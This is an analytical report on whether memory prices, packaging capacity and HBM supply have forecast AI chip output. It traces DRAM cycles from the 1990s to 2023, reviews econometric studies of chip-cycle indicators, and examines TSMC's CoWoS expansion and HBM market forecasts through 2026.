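The price peaks in years 2 and 3, but output doesn't peak until year 5. The factories ordered in year 2 would have been enough to bring the price back to $100. But in year 3 they are still under construction and the price is still $140, so makers order the same amount of capacity again. By year 5 the price is 57% below its peak and output is 80% higher.

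Real makers also keep producing in a glut because they have already paid for the factory. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) explains that it pays to run a factory as long as the price covers its cash operating costs. Output, which the industry measures in bits, can even grow without new factories, because makers keep upgrading their processes during downturns. Samsung's latest DRAM process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier.

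A fall in price is as ambiguous as a rise, because weak demand can cause a similar fall while reducing shipments instead of increasing them. Suppose that in year 5 buyers want 60,000 fewer chips at every price, and makers store chips rather than sell them below their running cost of $50. Makers then produce 180,000 chips, sell 130,000 and store 50,000. The price has halved since year 4 and shipments have fallen 7%, whereas in the original example the price fell 40% and shipments rose 29%.

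### The mid-1990s: a crash in price only

Microsoft Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, according to Patel and colleagues, while PC sales were also growing quickly. Memory makers had built little capacity during the slump of the late 1980s. Memory prices rose sharply in 1993 and 1994, and the leading makers' gross margins rose well above 50%.

Many of the era's 20 or so significant DRAM makers expanded. Capital spending rose to more than 30% of the value of chip production, and companies announced roughly 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996. Over the same two years, the shortage turned into a glut and prices fell by more than 60%.

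The factory announcements were a late signal. *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries* (Tan and Mathews, 2007) dates the peak in worldwide chip sales, relative to trend, to the third quarter of 1995 and the trough to the third quarter of 1998. Chip orders in the United States fell below current sales early in 1996, confirming the downturn a few months after it began.

The amount of memory that customers used kept growing. In Electronic Design's *The Longest Upswing in Semiconductor History* (2015), the memory analyst Jim Handy counted only four occasions in 40 years when weak demand significantly reduced the gigabytes of DRAM consumed in a quarter: 1974, 1986, 2001 and 2009. The price crash of 1996 was not followed by a fall in the amount of memory installed worldwide.

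### 2016–2019: a short dip in shipments

The next major boom lasted about nine quarters, and TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) attributes it to demand for general-purpose servers. The contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip peaked at about $8.19 in September 2018 and fell 64% to $2.94 by July 2019. Spot prices had started to weaken earlier in 2018, while memory makers were still reporting record profits. Patel and colleagues attribute the downturn to new supply and slower buying by hyperscalers, as customers used up their inventories.

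This time shipments did fall. SK Hynix's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, fell 2% from the previous quarter in the last quarter of 2018 and another 8% in the first quarter of 2019. They then grew by 13% and 23% in the next two quarters, while the price kept falling. By the third quarter of 2019, the company was shipping about 25% more bits than a year earlier (0.98 × 0.92 × 1.13 × 1.23 ≈ 1.25), at an average price nearly 60% lower.

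Nvidia's data center revenue also fell, from $792 million in the quarter ending October 2018 to $634 million in the quarter ending April 2019, probably because the same cloud companies had paused their purchases. It recovered to $968 million by the quarter ending January 2020. The weak memory spot price of 2018 was therefore a useful early warning for two or three quarters of AI chip sales, but a forecaster who expected those sales to stay low as long as memory prices did would have missed the recovery.

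The timing of the crash was hard to predict even for someone who understood the cycle. In February 2015, Handy expected technical problems to hold back investment for another two years and memory prices to collapse in the second half of 2017. Prices were still rising then and collapsed about a year later.

### 2020–2023: shortage, double ordering and glut

The COVID-19 pandemic increased demand for PCs and servers while disrupting factories and shipping. Buyers responded by ordering two or three times what they needed, and some placed years' worth of orders at once. According to Patel and colleagues, memory makers found it increasingly hard to tell real demand from panic buying.

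The contract price of the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose from $2.85 in late 2020 to $4.10 in the third quarter of 2021. Memory makers invested less eagerly than in earlier booms because they had just been through the 2019 slump, equipment was arriving late, and they preferred to upgrade existing factories.

In August 2021, with memory prices still at their peak, Morgan Stanley argued in a report titled "Winter is coming" that supply was catching up with demand and that price growth was close to its peak. The bank downgraded SK Hynix two steps, to "underweight", and cut its target for the company's share price from 156,000 won to 80,000. It made a similar call about HBM in 2024.

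The warning was right about prices but early. The contract price fell about 9% in October 2021, then declined only slowly until mid-2022. SK Hynix reported record revenue for the second quarter of 2022, by which time its shares had recovered and fallen again. The severe downturn came in the second half of the year. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 1.7 trillion won in the fourth quarter, its first in ten years, and its shares ended 2022 at 75,000 won. An investor who acted on the report had to wait about 16 months for the target price. The DDR4 contract price reached its low of about $1.30 in September 2023, 68% below its peak.

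Shipments fell more sharply than in 2019. In the quarter to early December 2022, Micron shipped about 25% fewer bits of DRAM than in the previous quarter, and its inventory rose from 139 days' worth of sales to 214. Some of the drop came from customers using up stocks they had bought during the shortage, so the amount of memory going into finished computers fell by less. Micron's shipments grew again in the next quarter, even though prices were still falling.

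Memory prices were a misleading indicator of AI growth in 2023. Nvidia's sales surged that year while ordinary memory was going through the worst of its glut. Demand from PCs and phones had collapsed, and AI servers were too small a part of the DRAM market to make up for it.

### Statistical tests of leading indicators

Economists have tested many possible predictors of chip cycles, usually against the dollar value of worldwide chip sales. A common tool is the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of itself and of all the others. *Determinants of the semiconductor industry cycles* (Liu, 2005) used one to test 12 possible explanations for sales growth between 1990 and 2001, including orders, inventories, capacity, producer prices and an index of chip company shares. Tan and Mathews object that Liu chose the variables by how often trade journals mentioned them,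 and that some overlap.

Tan and Mathews' model has five variables: chip sales, chip prices, factory capacity, processor speed and the GDP of 25 rich countries. Prices account for less than 1% of the variation in sales at every horizon up to ten quarters. Capacity accounts for almost 30% at six quarters, and GDP for about 90% at nine.

These percentages are fragile. The data cover only 40 quarters, from 1994 to 2004, and the model uses five past values of each variable. Each equation has 26 coefficients to estimate from about 35 usable observations, so the model could fit a good deal of noise. The result for GDP may also depend on the period. Circuits Assembly's *GDP a Poor Predictor of IC Market* reports Advanced Forecasting's finding that US GDP was a useful leading indicator in only five of 16 years. The useful period ran from the end of 2000 to the end of 2004, which is a large part of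 Tan and Mathews' sample.

Tan and Mathews also compared turning points over a longer period, 1976 to 2006. Sales turned before prices seven times, by an average of 2.7 quarters. Prices turned first five times, by an average of 4.4 quarters, and the two turned together four times. Prices led more often in the later years, which mildly supports using them as a leading indicator. But Tan and Mathews dated the turns with a statistical filter that uses later data to estimate the trend at each date, so a forecaster at the time could not have identified the turns as clearly.

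A later study, Tan's (2011) *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector*, found a more definite order for semiconductors, in which capacity utilization changes first, then sales, then price. This suggests that factory utilization is a better leading indicator than chip prices.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in other indicators. *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2013) examines monthly chip sales from 1991 to mid-2010 alongside inventories, equipment orders, new orders, industrial production and chip share prices. It uses an error-correction model, which combines short-term movements with a tendency to return to a long-run relationship. In the short run, influence often ran in both directions. Equipment orders, for example, may rise because chip sales have already risen.

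Aubry and Renou-Maissant (2014), in *Semiconductor industry cycles*, then compared several types of model on data not used to fit them. The Bayesian models start from a prior guess about each coefficient and move away from it only as far as the data justify, which limits overfitting. They forecast better than ordinary vector autoregressions or models based on past sales alone. Models that switch between a growth regime and a recession regime gave useful forecasts of turning points.

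*Forecasting the Semiconductor Industry Growth* (Liu and Weng, 2014) used a Bayesian method with 70 possible predictors, including producer prices and equipment orders, to forecast annual semiconductor sales growth from March 2009 to October 2012. At a 12-month horizon, the method's average error was 21% of the error from assuming that growth would stay the same, compared with 31% for a model based only on past sales. The difference between the two was not statistically significant at that horizon, but it was at most others.

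This success warrants caution. The test began near the bottom of the financial crisis, when assuming unchanged growth was an especially bad forecast, and it covered 44 months with only one recovery. The method's average error was also barely larger a year ahead (about 6 percentage points) than for the current month (about 5), whereas real forecasts usually get much worse further ahead. Liu and Weng did not report which of the 70 predictors contributed most to the method's accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about prices in particular.

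Over shorter horizons, simple statistical models based on recent sales can forecast chip sales better than industry experts. *Human vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2025) compared such models with the chip industry's own expert forecasts in 110 product categories. The experts, who met in the middle of the quarter they were forecasting, were more accurate than any model that used only earlier quarters. But when the models could also use sales from the quarter's first month, the best one had an average percentage error 39% lower than the experts'.

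All these tests use dollar sales, which limits what they can show about compute. Dollar sales combine price and quantity, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the five-year example above, revenue falls 23% in year 5 while output grows 29%, so even a perfect revenue forecast would have given the wrong direction for the number of chips.

### The equipment book-to-bill ratio

Orders for manufacturing equipment should give an earlier signal than chip sales, because chipmakers need the equipment before they can produce chips. For many years analysts followed the North American equipment industry's book-to-bill ratio, which divides the value of new orders by the value of equipment billed, with both averaged over three months. A ratio of 1.1 means suppliers received $110 of orders for every $100 they billed.

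A ratio above 1 was usually read as a sign of growth, and a ratio below 1 as a sign of contraction. In Liu and Weng's data, which run to 2012, the ratio averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a month at 0.9 was ordinary. SEMI's *Global Growth Slows in Fourth Quarter* also shows that equipment sales swung much more than chip sales from 2013 to 2018, so a large fall in equipment orders need not mean a large fall in chip sales.

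A high ratio shows that chipmakers are confident now, but it also means that more capacity will arrive in a year or two, which may push prices down.

The equipment makers' trade association stopped publishing its book-to-bill ratio in January 2017, during the server boom, and for a time published only billings. The US chip industry had dropped its own ratio, which covered chips, after 1996, so neither ratio was available to help forecast the 2022 glut.

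### What a price turn has predicted

One plausible summary of this history is that turns in memory prices have marked changes in profit and investment more reliably than changes in the volume of computing delivered. The three downturns mostly support it:

| Downturn | Fall in DRAM price | Profit and investment | Bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1998 | more than 60% | many makers left the market; capital spending had peaked in 1995 | no significant quarterly fall in consumption |
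| 2018–2019 | 64% | profits fell from record levels; makers cut investment | fell for two quarters at SK Hynix, then rose 25% above the previous year |
| 2021–2023 | 68% | large losses; makers cut investment sharply | fell steeply in late 2022, then recovered while prices were still falling |

Profit followed price in all three cases, though after 2021 it lagged by about a year. Investment followed price less closely when prices were rising than when they were falling. Memory makers built aggressively in the mid-1990s but stayed cautious in 2021, so similar price signals led to different amounts of new capacity.

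The statement about volume needs a larger correction, because shipments fell in two of the three downturns. In 2018, memory prices also weakened before Nvidia's data center revenue fell. Shipments fell for much less time than prices did, however. They fell when customers cut purchases and used up inventories, whereas the mid-1990s crash came mainly from too much new supply. Falling prices together with rising customer inventories would therefore have been a better warning of lower shipments than falling prices alone.

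Even a real drop in chip shipments may not affect the most advanced products. Flamm noted that in the 2001 slump, factories using 8-inch wafers, then close to the leading edge, ran at only 70–80% of capacity, while plants with the newest processes ran almost full. AI developers buy chips made with the newest processes, which helps explain why their chip supply could grow quickly in 2023 while makers of ordinary memory were cutting production.

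TrendForce attributes the price rise that began in the second half of 2025 to demand from AI and servers, so the price of ordinary memory may now depend on AI spending much more than it did in 2021.

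## Chip packaging capacity and accelerator waiting times, 2023–2026

In 2023, memory makers were in a deep slump while customers waited months for Nvidia's AI chips. The shortage was in advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Packaging has no public market price, so forecasters had to rely on TSMC's capacity plans, executives' statements and customers' waiting times.

### How CoWoS works

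In CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC makes a silicon wafer that carries wiring instead of processors. It attaches finished processors and HBM stacks to this wafer side by side, cuts the wafer into pieces called interposers, and mounts each piece on a substrate, the board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the interposer provides short, dense connections between processor and memory that conventional packaging can't match.

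An H100 needs thousands of these connections because it has five HBM stacks with 1,024 data lines each. The wires on an ordinary substrate are too coarse to fit that many lines between neighboring chips. According to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, the H100's chip family could hardly reach the memory speeds that large data center processors require without this kind of packaging.

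Packaging failures are expensive because TSMC has to discard the attached processor and memory too. Epoch AI estimates a yield (the share of packages that work) of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the version used in the H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips need CoWoS-L, which had lower yields at first. In mid-2025, CoWoS-L was still in short supply while inventories of CoWoS-S were growing.

The industry measures packaging capacity in 12-inch wafers a month, but a wafer holds fewer packages as they get larger. A lithography machine can print at most about 860 mm² in one exposure. TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times that area and plans packages 14 times that area for 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). By area alone, a wafer has room for at most about 15 of the current packages and 5 of the planned ones. Capacity in wafers can therefore grow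 much faster than the number of packages, although each larger package contains more computing power.

TSMC can add packaging capacity faster than it can build a chip factory. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports waits of seven to nine months or more for packaging equipment. According to TrendForce, packaging doesn't need the extreme-ultraviolet machines, costing over $150 million each, that leading-edge processors require. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

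Equipment orders could therefore give a forecaster at least nine months' notice of additional chip sales, because the equipment takes seven months to deliver and chips are sold about two months after packaging.

### TSMC's capacity targets, 2023–2026

TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said demand for CoWoS suddenly tripled in 2023 (TrendForce, *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years*, 2023). TSMC responded modestly at first, promising Nvidia an extra 10,000 wafers and planning to raise output by 1,000–2,000 wafers a month, according to TechPowerUp.

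By July TSMC planned a larger expansion. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei said that the company could make enough processors but couldn't package all of them. TSMC planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024, and Wei expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. In September Liu said that the shortage would last another year and a half, according to Shilov's *TSMC* (2023). T0@st's *TSMC Prediction* quotes Liu telling Nikkei Asia that TSMC was then meeting about 80% of customers' needs.

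The packaging shortage was a much better sign of the coming growth in AI compute than TSMC's total sales were. On the same July call, the company forecast that its revenue would fall about 10% in 2023 because demand was weak in almost every market except AI. AI processors made up only about 6% of its revenue.

A year later, Wei said CoWoS capacity had more than doubled but supply would stay tight through 2025. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes him as hoping for balance "in 2025 or 2026". In October 2024, TSMC said it would double capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to btarunr's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*.

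TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, so the table below uses the year-end figures that Epoch AI collected from industry reports. The estimate for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Growth rates are based on the midpoints of the ranges. The last forecast in the table is from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company.

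| End of year | CoWoS capacity at TSMC (wafers a month) | Growth during the year | Earlier forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× | 2×, TSMC, July 2023 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× | 2×, TSMC, October 2024 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (expected) | 1.9× | 1.26×, DIGITIMES, mid-2025 |

TSMC's capacity targets were good forecasts. It beat its 2024 target and came close in 2025. Its forecasts of when the shortage would end were poor because demand kept growing faster than it expected. In July 2023, it forecast that AI processors would bring in a low-teens percentage of its revenue within five years. On its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said advanced packaging alone would bring in about that share in 2026, although not all of this packaging is for AI.

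One reason to trust TSMC's capacity targets is that the company adjusts customers' requests downward. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said he believed every customer was telling the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If several companies each plan to win the same business, their honest forecasts add up to more chips than the market needs. TSMC also checks the progress of data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in inventory. Its targets therefore include some correction for double ordering, unlike raw order figures.

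The DIGITIMES forecast was much less accurate. DIGITIMES expected capacity of 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, about two-thirds of the current estimate, and considered a shortage that year fairly unlikely. It also expected growth in Nvidia's high-end shipments to slow and exports to China to fall sharply. Export restrictions did reduce Nvidia's sales in China, but demand elsewhere more than made up for the loss.

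### Waiting times for the H100

In February 2024, UBS analysts estimated that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported the estimate under a headline suggesting that near-term growth was peaking, which was a reasonable worry given the risk of double ordering. In April, the head of Dell's Taiwan business put the wait for an H100 at 8–12 weeks.

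But Nvidia's sales kept growing. The company reported data center revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter ending in January 2024, $22.6 billion for the next quarter and $35.6 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025. Measured in computing power, its sales in the last quarter of 2024 were 2.8 times those of a year earlier.

Waiting times can fall because supply grows, even while demand is strong. Suppose customers have 1 million chips on order and Nvidia delivers 100,000 a month, so a new customer waits ten months. If Nvidia then doubles deliveries to 200,000 a month while new orders come in at 150,000 a month, after six months the backlog is 700,000 chips and the wait is 3.5 months.

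Suppose deliveries stay at 100,000 chips a month. A wait of 3.5 months would require a backlog of 350,000. Even if nobody ordered any chips for six months, the backlog would still be 400,000, so customers would also have to cancel orders for 50,000.

If output is constant and no orders are cancelled, the wait for accelerators can fall by at most one month per month. A large, rapid fall therefore suggests that supply is growing, unless there is evidence that orders have collapsed. In early 2024, the public evidence pointed to growing supply. TSMC had announced in July 2023 that it would double its packaging capacity, and it was ahead of schedule.

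The wait for a single model can also be misleading when customers are switching to a newer one. By the last quarter of 2024, most of the AI chips Nvidia sold were H200s, which combine the H100's processor with more memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s that quarter. A short wait for the H100 at that point would have been weak evidence about overall demand for AI chips.

### How much of the capacity AI designers used

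Packaging was tightest some months after H100 waiting times fell. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 98% of the world's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83% and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. The remainder includes other chip designers' use and errors in the estimates, as well as any spare capacity.

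As with the H100, the easing came from growth in supply. Nvidia's demand doubled, from 187,000 CoWoS wafers used in 2024 to about 377,000 in 2025, so a forecaster who took the lower share as a sign of weakening demand would have been wrong.

These shares are compatible with Epoch AI's higher figure of over 90% for 2025. The 80–85% range in its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* covers the period after the shortage eased. Including the first quarter, when supply was very tight, raises the 2025 average to 87%.

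The rest of the difference comes mainly from the period over which Epoch AI measured supply. For the higher estimate, Epoch AI shifted the supply period back by eight weeks, to match the time when chips sold in 2025 were in packaging. Capacity was lower then, so this gives a total of 580,000–625,000 wafers. The 87% estimate implies a total of about 640,000 wafers, of which the four designers used about 560,000. Dividing the same 560,000 by the smaller total gives 90–97%. (Epoch AI describes the higher estimate as a share "by value", but only the HBM part of it uses dollar values. The packaging part counts wafers.)

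Packaging's share of spending is a weaker signal. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $4.0 billion on CoWoS in 2024 (18% of their spending on chip components) and $8.3 billion in 2025 (16%). The share fell because spending on memory grew even faster. The share can't show whether scarcity was pushing up the price of packaging, because Epoch AI assumes a fixed price for each type of CoWoS wafer ($12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L).

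TSMC's actual prices may not reflect scarcity well either. When asked in 2023 whether TSMC would charge more for CoWoS, Wei said customers cared most about assured supply, but added that TSMC would "sell our value". In July 2026 he said the company doesn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. If TSMC holds prices down during a shortage, capacity and lead times are better indicators of scarcity than prices.

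Forecasts based on packaging capacity also have to account for changes in computing power per wafer. Nvidia's use of CoWoS wafers doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the computing power it sold grew 2.9-fold between the third quarters of those years. Computing power per wafer therefore rose by a factor of roughly 1.4, though the periods don't match exactly. A forecaster who assumed computing power would grow only as fast as packaging capacity would have predicted twofold growth, well below both the actual growth and the trend.

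Some packaged chips also take a long time to reach customers, or never do. Nvidia wrote off about 600,000–700,000 H20s, chips designed for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. These chips had used packaging capacity without adding to the compute in operation.

### The shortage in 2026

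According to a widely repeated estimate, the gap between CoWoS supply and demand will narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* attributes this estimate to TrendForce's own tracking. But the TrendForce page it cites is a June news item summarizing an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News, which attributes the estimate to unnamed institutional investors. TrendForce's researchers were more cautious in *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (April 2026), where they reported that the shortage had spread to packaging equipment and substrates and expected it to begin easing by 2027.

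Even if the investors are right and the gap narrows, demand could still be growing. Suppose capacity was 100,000 wafers a month in mid-2026, about halfway between the estimates for the ends of 2025 and 2026. With a 20% gap, demand would be 125,000. If capacity reaches 130,000 in December and the gap is then 10%, demand will have grown to about 144,000.

The size of the gap has also been a poor guide to growth. In September 2023, Liu said TSMC could meet 80% of customers' needs, which implies a gap of 20%. Capacity has grown about sevenfold since then, but the estimated gap in mid-2026 was still 20%.

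TSMC executives have given different impressions of how tight packaging capacity still is. In July 2026, Wei said that tight capacity was limiting customers' growth. In August, Jun He, the vice president for advanced packaging, said that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand, according to TrendForce. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply.

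Wei was answering a question about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel. He welcomed it because more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more processor wafers, its main business. Jun He was presenting his own division's achievements. Both may have had reasons for their emphasis, but they agreed that demand still exceeded supply.

TSMC's capacity is also no longer a complete measure of supply. According to TrendForce's June news item, other packaging companies could add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. Two of these companies, Amkor and SPIL, have taken orders that TSMC couldn't fill.

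By then packaging was probably no longer the main limit on AI chips. Epoch AI dates the packaging bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025 and finds that HBM became the tighter constraint later in 2025. Processor wafers have become scarcer too. Wei said on TSMC's January 2026 call that cloud companies had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, and an analyst on the April call said that customers called wafers their biggest constraint.

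This is a marked change from 2025, when the four designers accounted for 10% to 12% of advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI's estimates. As with packaging, much of the difference between the estimates comes from the supply period. The 10% estimate uses the calendar year, when the world produced about 3.8 million wafers with 3- to 5-nanometer processes. The 12% estimate uses an earlier period, when supply was 3.2–3.5 million.

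Outbidding phone makers for wafers is harder now that AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometer process, which had a much smaller output. According to Epoch AI, the world produced about 1.4 million 3-nanometer wafers in 2025, while the four designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers of all types. If they doubled their use in 2026 and moved entirely to 3 nanometers, they would need more than half of the 2025 output. The immediate problem is smaller than this suggests, because the move is gradual and TSMC is adding capacity. But new factories take years to build, so the wafer shortage could outlast the packaging shortage.

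Packaging capacity will probably keep growing quickly. Chen reports that TSMC's output is likely to reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. If memory or processor wafers remain the tighter limit, some of that capacity will stand idle, and forecasts of chip output based on packaging capacity alone will be too high.

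## High-bandwidth memory, 2024–2026

As packaging capacity grew during 2025, memory began to limit AI chip production more than packaging did. Buyers and sellers renegotiate the price of HBM every year, and analysts follow the talks closely. If any component price can forecast compute, the price of HBM is a strong candidate.

### How memory makers build and sell HBM

An HBM stack usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die that exchanges data with the processor. Thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the layers. These vias let the stack move data much faster than an ordinary memory module, but they also make it hard to manufacture, because one bad connection can spoil the whole stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks will work (0.99⁸) and about 89% of 12-layer stacks (0.99¹²).

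The vias also take up space on each die, so a wafer of HBM holds fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM took 18% of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 but supplied only 8% of the bits. HBM therefore needed about 2.5 times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM ((18 ÷ 8) ÷ (82 ÷ 92)), so each extra bit of HBM displaced about 2.5 bits of ordinary memory. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of wafers and supply 13% of bits by the end of 2027, which would raise the ratio to about 2.9.

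Customers such as Nvidia test HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron before approving it, then negotiate volume and price for the following year. Nvidia opened its talks for 2026 in May 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025).

HBM suppliers keep their contract prices secret, but they publish total revenue and sometimes say how much of it comes from HBM. Epoch AI takes its annual market totals, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, from Micron's estimates of the whole market. To estimate a single quarter, Epoch AI divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share, as estimated by the analyst firm Counterpoint Research. For example, HBM revenue of $2 billion and a 20% share would imply a $10 billion market.

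Any figure for the price per gigabit is therefore an estimate or a leak. TrendForce sells its estimates in reports such as *HBM Market Outlook* (2026), and investment banks collect figures from industry contacts. Analysts usually quote prices per gigabit, while chip specifications use gigabytes (GB), which are eight times as large. HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips, cost about $1.50 per gigabit in 2026, according to 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026). That is $12 per gigabyte, or about $430 for a 36 GB stack.

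### Morgan Stanley's forecast of a glut

Morgan Stanley downgraded SK Hynix two steps and cut its share price target from 260,000 won to 120,000 won in "Winter looms", a report on the memory industry published on September 15, 2024. SK Hynix's shares fell as much as 11% on the next trading day and closed 6% lower, as Hwang (2024) reported in *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade*.

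Press accounts garbled Morgan Stanley's main figures. TrendForce News' *Morgan Stanley Predicts ‘DRAM Winter,’ But TrendForce Remains Less Pessimistic* (2024) gives HBM supply in 2024 as 250 billion gigabits and demand as 150 billion, a surplus of 67%. That supply would be 31 billion gigabytes. In an $18 billion market, each gigabyte would have cost 58 cents, about a twentieth of the real price.

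Morgan Stanley probably meant 25 billion and 15 billion gigabits in 2025. Other forecasts from the time support this reading. Nomura expected output to rise from 1.4 billion gigabytes in 2024 to 2.8–3 billion gigabytes (22–24 billion gigabits) in 2025, according to Futu, a brokerage site. Samsung expected supply and demand to balance at "25.0" in 2025, a figure that KED Global printed with the wrong unit.

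The bank had several reasons for expecting a surplus:

- Samsung was about to join SK Hynix and Micron as a supplier of Nvidia, so total supply would more than double in 2025.
- AI investment by ten large technology companies would grow only 8% in 2025, after 52% in 2024.
- Ordinary DRAM prices would peak in the last quarter of 2024 and decline until 2026, because demand for phones and PCs was weak.

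Exane BNP Paribas was even more pessimistic, expecting capacity of 400,000 wafers in 2025 and demand for only 168,000, according to Futu. Morgan Stanley itself had forecast an 11% HBM shortage for 2025 as recently as June, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2024).

Korean analysts objected that HBM makers build to order. One at Samsung Securities said SK Hynix would produce only what customers had contracted for, and asked why Nvidia would be seeking more supply from Samsung if a glut was coming. Shim and Bae (2024), in *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley's chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*, also quote a Shinyoung Securities forecast of a shortage of about 14%. SK Hynix and Samsung both said they had sold all their HBM through 2025. Both had an interest in saying so, but sold-out orders were still more direct evidence of HBM demand than the price of phone memory.

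Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market shrank from $7.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect, buying about 7 million stacks from Samsung in December alone, and then largely stopped buying. Sales recovered quickly and reached $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

Morgan Stanley's supply forecast was close. At $12 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys about 2.9 billion gigabytes, or 23 billion gigabits, compared with the bank's forecast of 25 billion. But customers bought all of that, roughly one and a half times the demand the bank expected. The bank's largest mistake was its forecast for AI investment, because hyperscaler capex rose about 70% in 2025 instead of the 8% it predicted. Samsung's entry also came late. In September 2025, TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* reported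 that Samsung had only just completed certification of its HBM3E with a major customer and begun limited shipments.

Morgan Stanley was partly right about prices. When Nvidia opened its talks in May 2025, buyers had more bargaining power than suppliers, and early offers for 2026 were well below 2025 prices. In September, TrendForce still expected a price war in HBM3E. That same month, Morgan Stanley reversed its view in its note *Memory supercycle* (2025), reposted on valley.town. By late 2025, SK Hynix had sold all its DRAM and NAND capacity through 2026, according to Wccftech.

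A glut of HBM by itself would have let designers build more chips, because memory would have been cheap and plentiful. The forecast was bad news for compute because it predicted weak demand. Morgan Stanley's figure of 15 billion gigabits, compared with Nomura's estimate for 2024, implied that HBM use would grow only 1.3-fold, but newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

### Memory's share of chip costs

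The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $12.1 billion on HBM in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. This accounts for nearly two-thirds of the growth in their spending on chip components. Epoch AI also estimates memory's share of that spending at the beginning and end of the period:

| Quarter | Memory's share | If only the cost of memory is uncertain | If all costs are wrong in the least favorable way |
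|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |

The narrower range varies memory's cost between its 5th and 95th percentiles and holds other costs at their medians. The wider range sets memory's cost at one extreme and all other costs at the opposite extreme. The wider ranges for the start and end of the period overlap, so memory's share could in principle have stayed the same. But Epoch AI would have had to underestimate the share at the start and overestimate it at the end. A consistent error, such as a price per gigabyte that is always 10% too high, would have raised both figures and left most of the increase in place.

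The increase came largely from chips using more memory. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, an H200 has 141 GB and a B300, the most advanced Blackwell chip, has 288 GB. Epoch AI takes a price for each generation of HBM from analysts' estimates, so its cost shares are not an independent measure of price. The shares would have risen in the same way if memory had been plentiful and designers had chosen to use more of it.

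The four designers' share of total HBM supply is better evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI estimates it at 64–68% for most of 2024, 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. Nvidia's share alone rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. The fourth-quarter figure is sensitive to assumptions about Nvidia's inventory, and Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual estimate of about 90%.

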